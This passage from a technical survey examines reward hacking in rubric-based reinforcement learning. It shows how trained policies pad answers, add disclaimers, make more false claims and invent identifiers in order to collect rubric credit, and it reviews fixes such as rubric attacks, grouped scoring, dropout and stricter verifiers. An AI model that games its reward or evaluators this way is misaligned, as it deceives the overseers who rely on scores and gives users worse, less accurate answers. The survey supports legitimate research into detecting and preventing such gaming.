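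| Reward | | 0.7 | 1.0 |

Adding a general criterion such as "contains no false medical claims" would make Response A win only if that criterion weighed more than 3, or about 23% of the enlarged total. With a weight of 2, Response B would still win, by 10/12 to 9/12.

### Preferred with the rubric, rejected without it

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues checked their trained policies for this problem. Their main comparison uses the medical run with the stronger verifier, GPT-OSS-120B, which gave relatively little false credit. The three panel models compared the final policy's responses with the starting model's on 500 prompts, once with the rubric and once without it. Without the rubric, the panel rated each response from 1 to 7 on five aspects and gave an overall score.

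The three judge models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. On the 432 prompts where neither method produced a tie, the two methods picked the same winner 27.8% of the time.

The ratings without the rubric show where the trained policy lost. The last column repeats the comparison on HealthBench prompts.

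| Aspect | Starting model | Trained policy | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

False credit from the training verifier can't explain the disagreement, because the panel models applied the rubric themselves. Still, quality fell less with a stronger verifier. With GPT-OSS-120B, overall quality fell by 0.95 in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 with GPT-4o-mini. Some of the larger medical loss may come from answers that hit the length limit, since the medical policy trained with GPT-4o-mini wrote roughly 8,500 characters on average, close to the maximum of 2,000 tokens.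 Even the best of the four policies, trained on science with GPT-OSS-120B, won only 37.6% of comparisons with its starting model.

On HealthBench, judges without a rubric preferred the starting model in 57% of untied cases. Mahmoud and colleagues link the smaller effects to HealthBench's more balanced criteria. Those criteria could explain why judgements with and without the rubric agreed more often there, but not why ratings without a rubric fell less, because the policy had trained on RubricHub and those judges didn't see HealthBench's criteria. A more likely reason for the smaller fall is that responses became only 1.7 times as long on HealthBench prompts, compared with 2.8 times on RubricHub prompts.

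### Mostly required content

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics caused the loss by rewarding what a response contains far more than they penalise its faults. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Presence-based criteria, which reward a response for containing something, accounted for 90.2% of the weight. Absence-based criteria, which require truth or the absence of a fault, accounted for 8.6%. The remaining weight belonged to criteria that fitted neither class.

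| Type of criterion | Share of weight (%) | Met by starting model (%) | Met by trained policy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes a specific claim | 49.4 | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Lists certain items | 17.9 | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Mentions a topic | 3.3 | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Gives a disclaimer or safety advice | 8.4 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| Has a certain style | 11.3 | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| **All presence-based** | 90.2 | 27.6 | 42.5 |
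| Makes no false statements | 3.6 | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Leaves something out | 5.0 | 59.4 | 53.0 |
| **All absence-based** | 8.6 | 51.6 | 49.6 |

The gain of 14.9 points on presence-based criteria adds about 13.4 points to the average score, while the loss of 2.0 points on absence-based criteria subtracts less than 0.2. A policy can therefore break more prohibitions while barely lowering its reward.

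Criteria for disclaimers and safety advice account for about a fifth of the total gain, although they carry only 8.4% of the weight. Disclaimers and safety advice are easy to add to almost any medical answer. The trained policy met these criteria more than twice as often as the starting model, yet its safety rating fell slightly.

After training, the policy met the criteria that check for false statements slightly more often, even though the judges' rating of its factual correctness fell by 0.85. These criteria carry only 3.6% of the weight, so they would have had little influence even if they had reflected the decline.

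*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests testing such rubrics by asking whether a poor response could easily get full marks. One warning sign is that most points reward quantity, such as more tips, examples or citations, with little attention to relevance or correctness. A rubric can set a minimum number of items if it also requires each item to be distinct and verifiable, so that padding doesn't raise the score.

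### Errors nobody listed

Faults are harder to list than required content because they depend on the response as well as the question. Whoever writes the nosebleed rubric can look up the standard treatment and list its steps, but would have to guess that some response would make the claim about aspirin in order to forbid it. A general criterion against false claims avoids the guessing, but the verifier then has to know enough medicine to recognise every error.

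In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether medical rubrics catch errors that the rubric writers didn't anticipate. They had another model insert one error of a chosen type, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, into answers written by OpenAI's o3, without regard to the rubric. They then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the altered answers, with two reviewers per answer, and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

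Such errors often left the score unchanged on all three medical benchmarks that Farrow and colleagues tested, including HealthBench. In one example, multiplying a dose by a hundred made no appreciable difference to the score. The rubrics detected errors best when a criterion checked the altered fact, and worst when the error was an unexpected addition. Verifier mistakes could also explain some of the unchanged scores, but the difference between types of error is consistent with gaps in the rubrics' coverage.

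Criteria about specific facts can catch some false claims. Farrow and colleagues scored 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers with rubrics whose author had access to the relevant knowledge. They measured the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher, counting ties as half. On the hardest pairs, this share was 0.792, and it fell to 0.662 when they removed the criteria that checked facts, because ties rose from 3.6% to 39%. A criterion for the correct dose catches a wrong dose, but it doesn't catch a separate false claim in a response that gives the right dose.

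### When longer answers pay

If every criterion checks only whether something is present, adding a sentence can raise the reward but can hardly lower it. The policy doesn't see the rubric during training, so it benefits from including anything that might meet a criterion. Suppose each extra sentence has a 10% chance of meeting a new criterion worth 5% of the weight, and a 10% chance of containing a false claim that no criterion forbids. On average, twenty extra sentences would raise the reward by 0.1 and add two false claims, so the reward would favor longer responses even though no criterion mentions length.

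Mahmoud and colleagues' results fit this account. The average medical response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. They followed each prompt through eight checkpoints and found that longer responses tended to meet a larger share of the presence-based criteria, with a correlation of 0.53. The correlation was zero for absence-based criteria.

Responses that met more presence-based criteria also tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but not a higher proportion of them (−0.01). This suggests that the longer responses contained more errors mainly because they made more claims. The judges score factual correctness by counting errors, giving a 5 for one or two minor ones and a 3 for three or four. A policy can therefore lose points for correctness by writing more, even if each claim is as reliable as before.

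*Baichuan-M2* (2025) reports that a medical model's responses tended to "cover everything" under rubric training, which made them repetitive and tiring to read. Its developers added a bonus for short answers that applies only when quality is already adequate.

*QUBRIC* gives another example, from outside medicine. In a comparison run on ordinary open-ended queries, 66.6% of the criteria checked specific facts, while only 7.3% limited what the response should cover. During training, responses grew by 56%, from about 14,000 to 22,000 characters, and hedging language more than doubled. On validation prompts, the policy met the scope criteria 30 percentage points less often.

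The main *QUBRIC* run used rewritten queries that described a specific scenario and often limited the length of the answer. Only 37.7% of its criteria checked specific facts, and 24.6% checked steps of reasoning. *QUBRIC* describes the responses in this run as concise, but they also grew, from about 3,000 to 5,000 characters, a proportional increase at least as large as in the comparison run. The rewritten queries kept answers short from the start but didn't stop them from growing. Because the queries and criteria changed together, the comparison also can't isolate the effect of the mix of criteria.

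Scalar reward models can cause the same problem. When *QUBRIC* trained the same starting policy with Skywork-Reward-V2, responses quickly grew past the benchmarks' length limits, and the score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts fell from 71.0 to 25.8. With a length penalty, the score was 71.4, compared with 68.6 for rubrics on the original queries, but the paper reports that training was still unstable.

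### A run with shorter answers

Rubric training can make responses shorter. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on prompts from AdvancedIF, a benchmark of complex instructions. Each prompt had about seven expert-written criteria, and Gemini-3-Flash was the verifier. After 25 steps, the average score on 81 validation prompts had risen from 0.756 to 0.795, and responses had shortened by 33%, from 1,097 to 733 tokens.

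The type of criterion is a plausible reason for the difference. The largest gains in *Autorubric* were on criteria about style, phrasing and format, which an extra sentence can violate. In RubricHub, an extra sentence mostly gives the response another chance to mention a required fact. *Autorubric*'s starting responses were also more than twice as long as those of Mahmoud and colleagues' starting model, so there was more to cut.

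The short training run probably isn't the reason, because Mahmoud and colleagues' policy's responses on HealthBench were already 9% longer after 25 steps, although the steps in the two projects aren't the same size. Verifier bias against long answers is also an unlikely explanation, because in a separate test by Rao and Callison-Burch, Gemini-3-Flash identified only 2 of 14 overlong chatbot responses as too long.

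Average length on the training prompts fell from 1,158 tokens in the first pass through the data to 782 in the third, then rose to 1,452 in the fifth. The rubric score rose from 0.774 to 0.825 over the first three passes, then fell to 0.698. This differs from the failure in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs because the later, longer responses were worse even by the rubric.

The improvement at step 25 is also uncertain. Rao and Callison-Burch chose that checkpoint from ten because it scored highest on the same 81 prompts. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses, the gain shrank from 0.039 to 0.023 and was no longer statistically significant. They didn't compare the responses without the rubric, so their results don't show whether the shorter answers were better overall.

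### The judges' instructions

The judges who preferred Mahmoud and colleagues' starting model had no prompt-specific criteria, but they had detailed instructions to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a response with many items, several of them wrong, below a shorter one that is fully accurate. That comparison closely describes the difference between the trained policy and the starting model. Two of the five aspects, conciseness and relevance, also penalise padding.

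The preference for the starting model therefore depends partly on a particular view of quality. Someone who wants a thorough answer might accept more padding for the extra content. All three judges rated the trained policy lower overall, by between 0.74 and 1.39 points, but they were following the same instructions. Language-model judges often favour long answers, so simply asking them for the better response might have weakened or even reversed the preference.

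Rubric training can also raise ratings given without a rubric, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' medical experiment. But they started from a base model with no further training, which had much more room to improve than the instruction-tuned model Mahmoud and colleagues used.

### Evidence about the cause

Mahmoud and colleagues trained each policy only once and describe their evidence on the mechanism as correlational. Other changes during training could also have made responses longer or less accurate.

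An unlucky training run is an unlikely explanation, because a separate project got a similar result. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same starting model on the same medical data with a different verifier, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. GPT-5.4 judged the results using Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions. The trained policy won only 10.6% of comparisons with its starting model, and 22.1% on HealthBench.

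Ryu and colleagues also changed the reward, which tests the cause more directly than a correlation does. They describe an ordinary rubric score as recall, the share of the desired content that a response contains. It leaves out precision, the share of the response that is both necessary and correct. A reward that combined the two produced responses with similar coverage that were 2.6 times shorter. The win rate rose to 68.0% on the medical prompts and 74.1% on HealthBench.

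This is good evidence that the missing penalty caused much of the loss, although the new reward targets the same faults the judge's instructions emphasise. Ryu and colleagues report that their policy still beat the starting model when the judge had different instructions, so the match between reward and judge probably doesn't fully explain the improvement.

The faults of a shopping assistant in *QUBRIC* are easy to count, so this evidence depends less on a judge's taste. The table compares policies trained with rewards that code can check, with rubrics written for each query, and with those rubrics plus five general criteria for particular faults.

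| Reward | Helpfulness | Repeated products (%) | Invented product identifiers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks by code only | 54.8 | 2.8 | 11.3 |
| Rubrics for each query | 69.7 | 13.2 | 29.5 |
| Rubrics for each query and five general criteria | 68.8 | 1.6 | 7.7 |

With rubrics for each query, the assistant scored higher on helpfulness but invented more than twice as many product identifiers. The five extra criteria removed most of these faults and reduced helpfulness only slightly, so meeting the other criteria did not require the faults. However, the developers had to know which faults to look for in order to write the extra criteria.

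### What human experts preferred

People may not agree with language-model judges about rubric-trained responses. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), machine-learning experts compared research plans written by a model before and after rubric training, and preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of judgements (±5.3 percentage points). When the experts were unanimous, the trained model won 31 comparisons and lost 2. Its plans scored an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 before training.

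The experts also marked the plans against the rubric, which may have drawn their attention to the content that training had rewarded. Even so, they rated the trained model's plans as both sounder and better at meeting the requirements. Wide coverage may also help a research plan more than it helps an answer to a patient's question. Mahmoud and colleagues relied entirely on language models to compare whole medical answers.

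## What makes criteria harder to game?

Developers can repair a gamed rubric by adding a criterion that penalizes the fault, as with *QUBRIC*'s shopping assistant, but only if they already know about the fault. Researchers have also tried finding faults before training, preventing high scores on easy criteria from offsetting low scores on hard ones, changing the criteria while the policy learns, and making the verifier stricter. The choice of judge matters when evaluating the results, because a judge related to the training verifier may share the weaknesses that the policy has learned to exploit.

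### Criteria against known faults

Viswanathan and colleagues added the universal requirement to every checklist after some policies wrote overviews instead of answers. It also rules out excessive or off-topic information and requires a tone that suits the context. It has the maximum weight of 100, but its influence depends on the rest of the checklist. For the question about dyspraxia in the fire service, the other five items have a total weight of 420, so the universal requirement is 19% of the total, and a response that fails it completely can still score 81%. Every checklist policy in the main comparison was trained with the requirement, so the results don't show how much it helped.

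In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) at Meta added criteria to discourage reward hacking. They also trained a rubric writer on a small set of expert-written examples and fine-tuned a verifier on human verdicts. *Rubric Dropout* describes the added criteria as a fixed set that penalises known failures, and notes that someone has to write them.

Meta's method raised the score of the company's large model Llama 4 Maverick by 6.7 points on the AdvancedIF benchmark. People wrote the benchmark's 1,645 prompts and their criteria, and a response succeeds only if OpenAI's o3-mini marks every criterion as met. A policy therefore can't make up for a missed instruction by meeting several easier ones. He et al. also report strong results on IFEval, where programs check the responses, and say that separate tests support both the fine-tuned verifier and the extra criteria. But the 6.7-point gain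 comes from the whole method, and AdvancedIF's prompts are designed not to test factual accuracy, so a policy could follow instructions better and still make more false claims.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for faults before any policy trains on the rubric. Their method, RubricArmor, works as follows:

1. An attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes its fault.
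2. The verifier marks the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
3. A quality judge that can't see the rubric decides whether the fault is present and does serious harm.
4. A repair model revises the rubric to catch the fault.
5. The verifier marks the answer again, and a reviewer checks that the revision has kept the other valid criteria. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the answer now loses marks and the reviewer approves.

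In one example, an answer correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds a check that catches the error. The repair process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on nine sets of labelled response pairs, counting ties as half correct. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite wrote all the rubrics below.

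| Rubric | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 70.1 |
| Refinement through differentiation | 74.0 |
| Attacker describes faults but writes no answer | 71.7 |
| Attacker writes an answer without a deliberate fault | 72.8 |
| Full RubricArmor | 77.1 |

RubricArmor's gain depends on having an actual bad answer to test the rubric against. Longer rubrics don't explain the gain, since the average number of criteria on JudgeBench grew only from 4.36 to 4.66. The repaired rubrics also improved accuracy with five other verifiers. These are the most independent results for RubricArmor because the correct choices come from the benchmarks' labels.

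On questions with correct answers, RubricArmor improves accuracy less when the model writing the rubrics is stronger. On JudgeBench, it raised accuracy from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1. Part of the gain with Gemini may come from making the weaker model work out the answer. On the less factual Chat-Hard pairs, GLM-5.1 gained more than it did on JudgeBench, rising from 72.6% to 78.0%.

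Yang and colleagues also trained policies on 2,000 user queries with GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier. The table shows the policies' win rates on AlpacaEval, corrected for response length.

| Policy | Before training (%) | Prompt-only rubrics (%) | Refinement through differentiation (%) | RubricArmor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 15.6 | 18.2 | 22.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 28.9 | 30.2 | 31.9 | 33.6 |
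| Qwen3-4B | 40.0 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 42.4 |

RubricArmor leads refinement through differentiation by 0.5 to 1.8 points. With 805 test prompts, sampling error could explain any one of these leads, though all of them favor RubricArmor. The judge was GPT-4.1, from the same family as the training verifier. It also graded the policies on HealthBench-Hard, where RubricArmor had the best average for all three. The physicians' criteria in that benchmark were independent of training, but the judge wasn't.

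These runs are a weak test of resistance to gaming because they are short. Three passes through 2,000 prompts in batches of 128 make only about 47 updates, while quality in *Rubric Dropout*'s medical run kept improving until about step 240. The attacker is also only a stand-in for a policy under training. The same model writes the rubric, attacks it, judges the fault and reviews the repair, so any fault it doesn't rate as serious will survive every round.

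### Criteria that count only together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* keeps the content of the criteria but changes how their scores are combined. With a weighted sum, a response can miss the most important decision and make up the lost points with easy additions. For example, a policy trained with an ordinary rubric answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which requires that long text not bury the advice to seek care.

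The proposed repair, ProRubric, sorts each rubric's criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a professional protocol. In medical triage these are ruling out dangerous causes, working out the diagnosis, and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the response meets all its criteria and avoids a failure condition, such as delaying urgent care:

reward = Σ Wₖ Sₖ / Σ Wₖ

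Here Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in group k, and Sₖ is 1 if the group passes and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a group has two criteria of equal weight. The policy meets the hard one 20% of the time and the easy one 50% of the time, independently. Under a weighted sum, raising either rate by 50 points adds 25% of the group's weight to the expected reward. If the group is rewarded only when both criteria are met, raising the hard criterion's rate by 50 points still adds 25%, but raising the easy one's adds only 10%.

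The main experiment trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts for 300 steps with Doubao-mini as the verifier. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, from a different developer, graded the results on HealthBench. "Coverage" is the score on each prompt's own criteria. "Appropriateness" is the score on physicians' criteria not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear. Each figure is the average of three training runs.

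| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric without failure conditions | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Changing only how the criteria are combined recovers about a third of the lost appropriateness. This improvement over the weighted sum is well supported, since GPT-5.6-luna, a judge from a third developer, gives almost the same ranking of the methods. In blind comparisons without a rubric, ProRubric's policy also beat the weighted-sum policy in 83% of decided medical pairs, with both limited to 2,048 tokens.

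Halving the response limit made answers 42% shorter but left appropriateness almost unchanged. A length limit still lets the policy fill a shorter answer with whatever earns the most points. Ryu and colleagues got much better answers, which were also shorter, with a reward that penalised unnecessary and incorrect content. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* notes that evaluations of frontier models now penalise long answers on HealthBench. Such a penalty reduces how much padding can raise a test score, but it doesn't correct the reward used to train the policy.

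The row with one overall score shows what Gunjal and colleagues call implicit aggregation, a hybrid of a rubric and a holistic judgement. In medicine, it does as well as ProRubric and doesn't require anyone to prepare groups. In science, where criteria often require a full derivation, the hybrid and the unchanged groups each recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. But a hybrid is harder to inspect, because one rating doesn't show which criteria the response met.

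None of these rewards brought appropriateness back to the untrained model's level. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-luna grade without a rubric, they differ on whether ProRubric's policy is better than the untrained model. ProRubric still adds up the scores of its groups, so extra material can raise the reward, and its policy's responses average 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

To measure how much of the incentive remains, researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded the change in reward. A harmless paraphrase changed each reward by about one point.

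| Edit | Weighted sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without explaining it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

ProRubric now penalizes the needless test, but deleting the most important advice lowers the score by little more than a paraphrase changes it. This may be because many of the untrained model's answers already fail the group that contains the advice, so the deletion can't lower their score for that group. Requiring every criterion in a group to hold gives weak guidance to a policy that rarely meets most of them. When the researchers put all the criteria into a single group, every response got the same reward in about two thirds of the response groups in training, so the policy learned nothing from those groups.

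Imitation may be a better choice for this problem. Fine-tuning the same model on the example responses that come with the medical rubrics gave an appropriateness of 66.3, well above the untrained model. It also gave about the same HealthBench score as ProRubric. But it lowered accuracy on MedQA, a medical examination, by 5.7 points, while ProRubric lowered it by only 0.1. Rubric training seems more useful when good examples are scarce or when the policy must keep abilities that the examples don't show.

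### New criteria during training

Even a carefully repaired rubric can become outdated as the policy learns to produce new kinds of response. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) therefore adds criteria during training. A second model, o3-mini, compares pairs of responses and writes down how they differ. According to *Rubric Armor*, each pair contains one response from the policy and one reference response. If the policy starts opening every answer with a summary of what follows, the comparison can reveal the habit and lead to a criterion against it.

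Updating the rubric during training responds directly to policy drift because the rubric writer works from the policy's current responses. The changes don't disrupt GRPO as long as the verifier grades all responses in a group on the same criteria. But a new criterion is added only after the behaviour it addresses has appeared. If o3-mini, the rubric writer, is biased towards a superficial feature, the new criteria may reward it.

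Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on a general set of prompts and an expert set, with eight comparisons per prompt. Both versions of the method beat training with fixed human-written rubrics and training with a judge's overall ratings. The test rubrics stayed fixed and contained none of the new criteria written by o3-mini, so the policy couldn't improve its test score just by meeting those criteria. But the score still depended on rubrics, so a fault that the test criteria didn't cover would not have lowered it.

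*DR Tulu* (2025) uses evolving rubrics, which change with the responses, to train a research assistant that searches the web over many steps. The assistant's instructions require it to support every non-trivial claim with retrieved evidence. Evolving rubrics suit this task because nobody can list in advance every fact the searches will turn up.

Fan and Yoon provide a useful test of whether the changes themselves matter, or only the better rubric that they produce. Their method, MetaRubric, alternates between training the policy and revising the rubric. A criterion that "considers the patient's location", for example, might become one that "asks for the patient's location". They then trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B with the final rubric from the start. On HealthBench-Hard's accuracy criteria, the results were:

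| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 8.83 |
| Final rubric, used from the start | 9.04 |
| Initial rubric, fixed throughout, ordinary GRPO | 10.56 |
| MetaRubric, with the rubric changing during training | 13.02 |

A policy trained only on the final rubric did worse than one trained on the original. This suggests that a rubric must match the policy's current mistakes, but the evidence is one training run per method, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. MetaRubric's policy also had stricter grading and other changes to its reward, so not all of its lead over ordinary GRPO can be attributed to the changing rubric.

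Revising criteria based on a policy's responses can also make the rubric give credit for that policy's recurring flaws. Fan and Yoon guard against this by accepting a new wording only if it improves agreement with a reference panel on separate responses and a reviewer confirms that the original requirement is unchanged. By the end of training, they had revised 45.2% of the HealthBench criteria, and the average criterion had grown from 40.8 to 46.3 words.

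### Randomly leaving criteria out

*Rubric Dropout* varies which existing criteria count toward the reward instead of writing new ones. At each training step, it removes a random share of a prompt's criteria but keeps at least three, and it scores all responses in a group on the same remaining criteria. The verifier marks the whole rubric in one call anyway, so the method needs no extra grading.

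Suppose a rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. One response leads the group because of a single criterion, while another has an equal lead spread across five. If dropout removes a random half of the criteria, the first response loses its lead half the time. The second loses its whole lead only when dropout removes all five of its criteria, which happens in one of 252 possible selections. Dropout therefore makes learning from a one-criterion shortcut noisier than learning from a broad improvement.

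The average reward still favours both responses equally, apart from a change of scale, so the shortcut still raises the reward. A template that wrongly gets credit on five criteria at once is also as well protected as a real improvement on five. *Rubric Dropout* presents the noise argument as an intuition and doesn't claim to establish why the method works.

The experiments used the same verifier (GPT-4o-mini), reference judge (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and tests as the untreated runs. The science test was ResearchQA, a set of questions about research. Each cell gives the average reference score over steps 400 to 600, with the best score from the whole run in brackets.

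| Subject and policy size | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8 billion | 28.2 (31.2) | 29.2 (30.9) | 30.1 (31.5) |
| Medicine, 4 billion | 23.2 (27.9) | 23.9 (28.0) | 26.2 (28.8) |
| Medicine, 1.7 billion | 16.3 (19.8) | 18.0 (20.1) | 16.3 (19.8) |
| Science, 8 billion | 50.4 (67.5) | 56.8 (69.4) | 57.4 (69.8) |
| Science, 4 billion | 41.6 (63.2) | 47.0 (62.6) | 43.7 (63.4) |
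| Science, 1.7 billion | 34.4 (50.3) | 36.8 (53.6) | 37.8 (52.3) |

Dropout raised the late score in eleven of the twelve comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. It made much less difference to the best score. In the 8-billion-parameter medical runs, stopping at the peak without dropout would have produced a policy scoring 31.2, better than the late average with either dropout rate. Dropout is therefore most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop training.

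The judge came from a different model family than the verifier, which makes these results more convincing than those for RubricArmor's policies. But most settings had only one training run. A second run of the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout scored 23.1, down from 26.2 in the first and slightly below the run without dropout, so differences of two or three points in medicine could be chance. The gains of 6.4 and 7.0 points for the largest science policy are harder to attribute to chance, although nobody repeated those runs.

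Dropping criteria also left most of the false credit in place. In the 8-billion-parameter medical runs, the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini accepted and Claude rejected fell from 40.4% without dropout to 37.2% with half the criteria dropped. Both judges marked responses against rubrics, so their scores are also little help in detecting padding or errors that no criterion covers.

Too much dropout removes the useful guidance along with the shortcuts. At 60% dropout, the late medical score fell to 27.7, below the score without dropout. POW3R, which gives extra weight to the criteria on which a group's responses differ most, scored even lower, at 27.0. It may concentrate training on the criteria that the policy is learning to exploit, though the experiment used a simplified version of the method.

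Repeated criteria weaken ordinary dropout. If three criteria reward the same fact and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped only 12.5% of the time. Block dropout groups criteria with similar wording and removes them together, so the fact stops earning points 50% of the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the six reported comparisons. The largest gain was for the 4-billion-parameter medical policy, where ordinary dropout had done better by 1.1 points in an earlier pair of runs.

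### Stricter verdicts

The other half of MetaRubric is meant to stop the verifier from crediting missing content. For each criterion, Fan and Yoon ask the judge for three scores between 0 and 1 and use the lowest:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Satisfaction measures whether the response fulfils the criterion, coverage measures whether it contains the required information or action, and support measures whether the evidence backs it up. If the response never asks for the stent patient's location, the judge might give 0.9 for satisfaction, 0.1 for coverage and 0.8 for support, making the credit 0.1 instead of 0.9. Because the same judge gives all three scores, this works only if it detects the omission when asked about it directly.

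A second check depends less on that judge. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reads only the policy's response and answers multiple-choice questions about facts the response should contain. Fan and Yoon keep only questions that the model can't answer without the response, so vague statements on the right topic shouldn't help. MetaRubric also multiplies the rubric score by (1 + Q)/2, where Q is the lowest of three overall ratings for relevance, coherence and concision. A response that meets every criterion but has a Q of 0.2 gets at most 0.6. This is another hybrid of a rubric and holistic judgement, but the experiments didn't test the multiplier separately.

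PubMedQA is the most independent test of MetaRubric. It consists of yes, no or maybe questions about medical research abstracts, scored against fixed labels.

| Policy | Before training (%) | GRPO, fixed rubric (%) | Best of three other training algorithms (%) | MetaRubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6 | 72.4 | 76.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.2 | 70.0 | 76.6 | 76.8 |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0 | 51.6 | 70.8 | 72.0 |

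MetaRubric beats ordinary GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 points, but it beats the best of the other algorithms by only 0.2 to 1.8. Most of the gain over GRPO is therefore available without changing the rubric or the verifier. On the open-ended tests, which GPT-5.5 judged, removing the evidence checks from the 4-billion-parameter policies' training lowered scores by 1.2 points on HealthBench-Hard and 2.6 on a dental imaging test, while freezing the wording and weights of the criteria lowered them by 3.2 and 4.4. Adapting the rubric seems to have helped more than making the verdicts stricter.

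### The price of a stronger verifier

A better verifier is a simpler way to reduce false credit, as the much lower exploitation rates with GPT-OSS-120B suggest. The main objection is the cost of marking every response. *Rubric Dropout* lists GPT-4o-mini at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at $3 and $15.

Each run in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* uses 64 prompts per step, eight responses per prompt and 300 steps, which produces 153,600 responses. If the verifier marks each response in a single call with 3,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, a run of this size would cost about $160 with GPT-4o-mini and about $3,700 with Claude. The difference is large for a researcher repeating many runs, but small for a company training a commercial model. Longer responses, larger batches and a separate call for each criterion would raise the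 cost.

Developers who run their own verifier need computing time to grade responses. Viswanathan and colleagues used eight H100 GPUs for 92 hours to grade theirs with 25 scores per checklist item. Taking five scores instead cut this to 40 hours and worked about as well on IFEval and InFoBench, but the gains on FollowBench became less consistent, especially for constraints on content and situation.

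A cheap verifier can also supply the training rewards while a stronger, unrelated judge checks the policy from time to time. At the prices above, having Claude grade 1,000 test responses every 20 steps would add about $360 to the $160 run. The policy could still learn to game GPT-4o-mini, but the developer would see Claude's scores fall and could go back to an earlier checkpoint.
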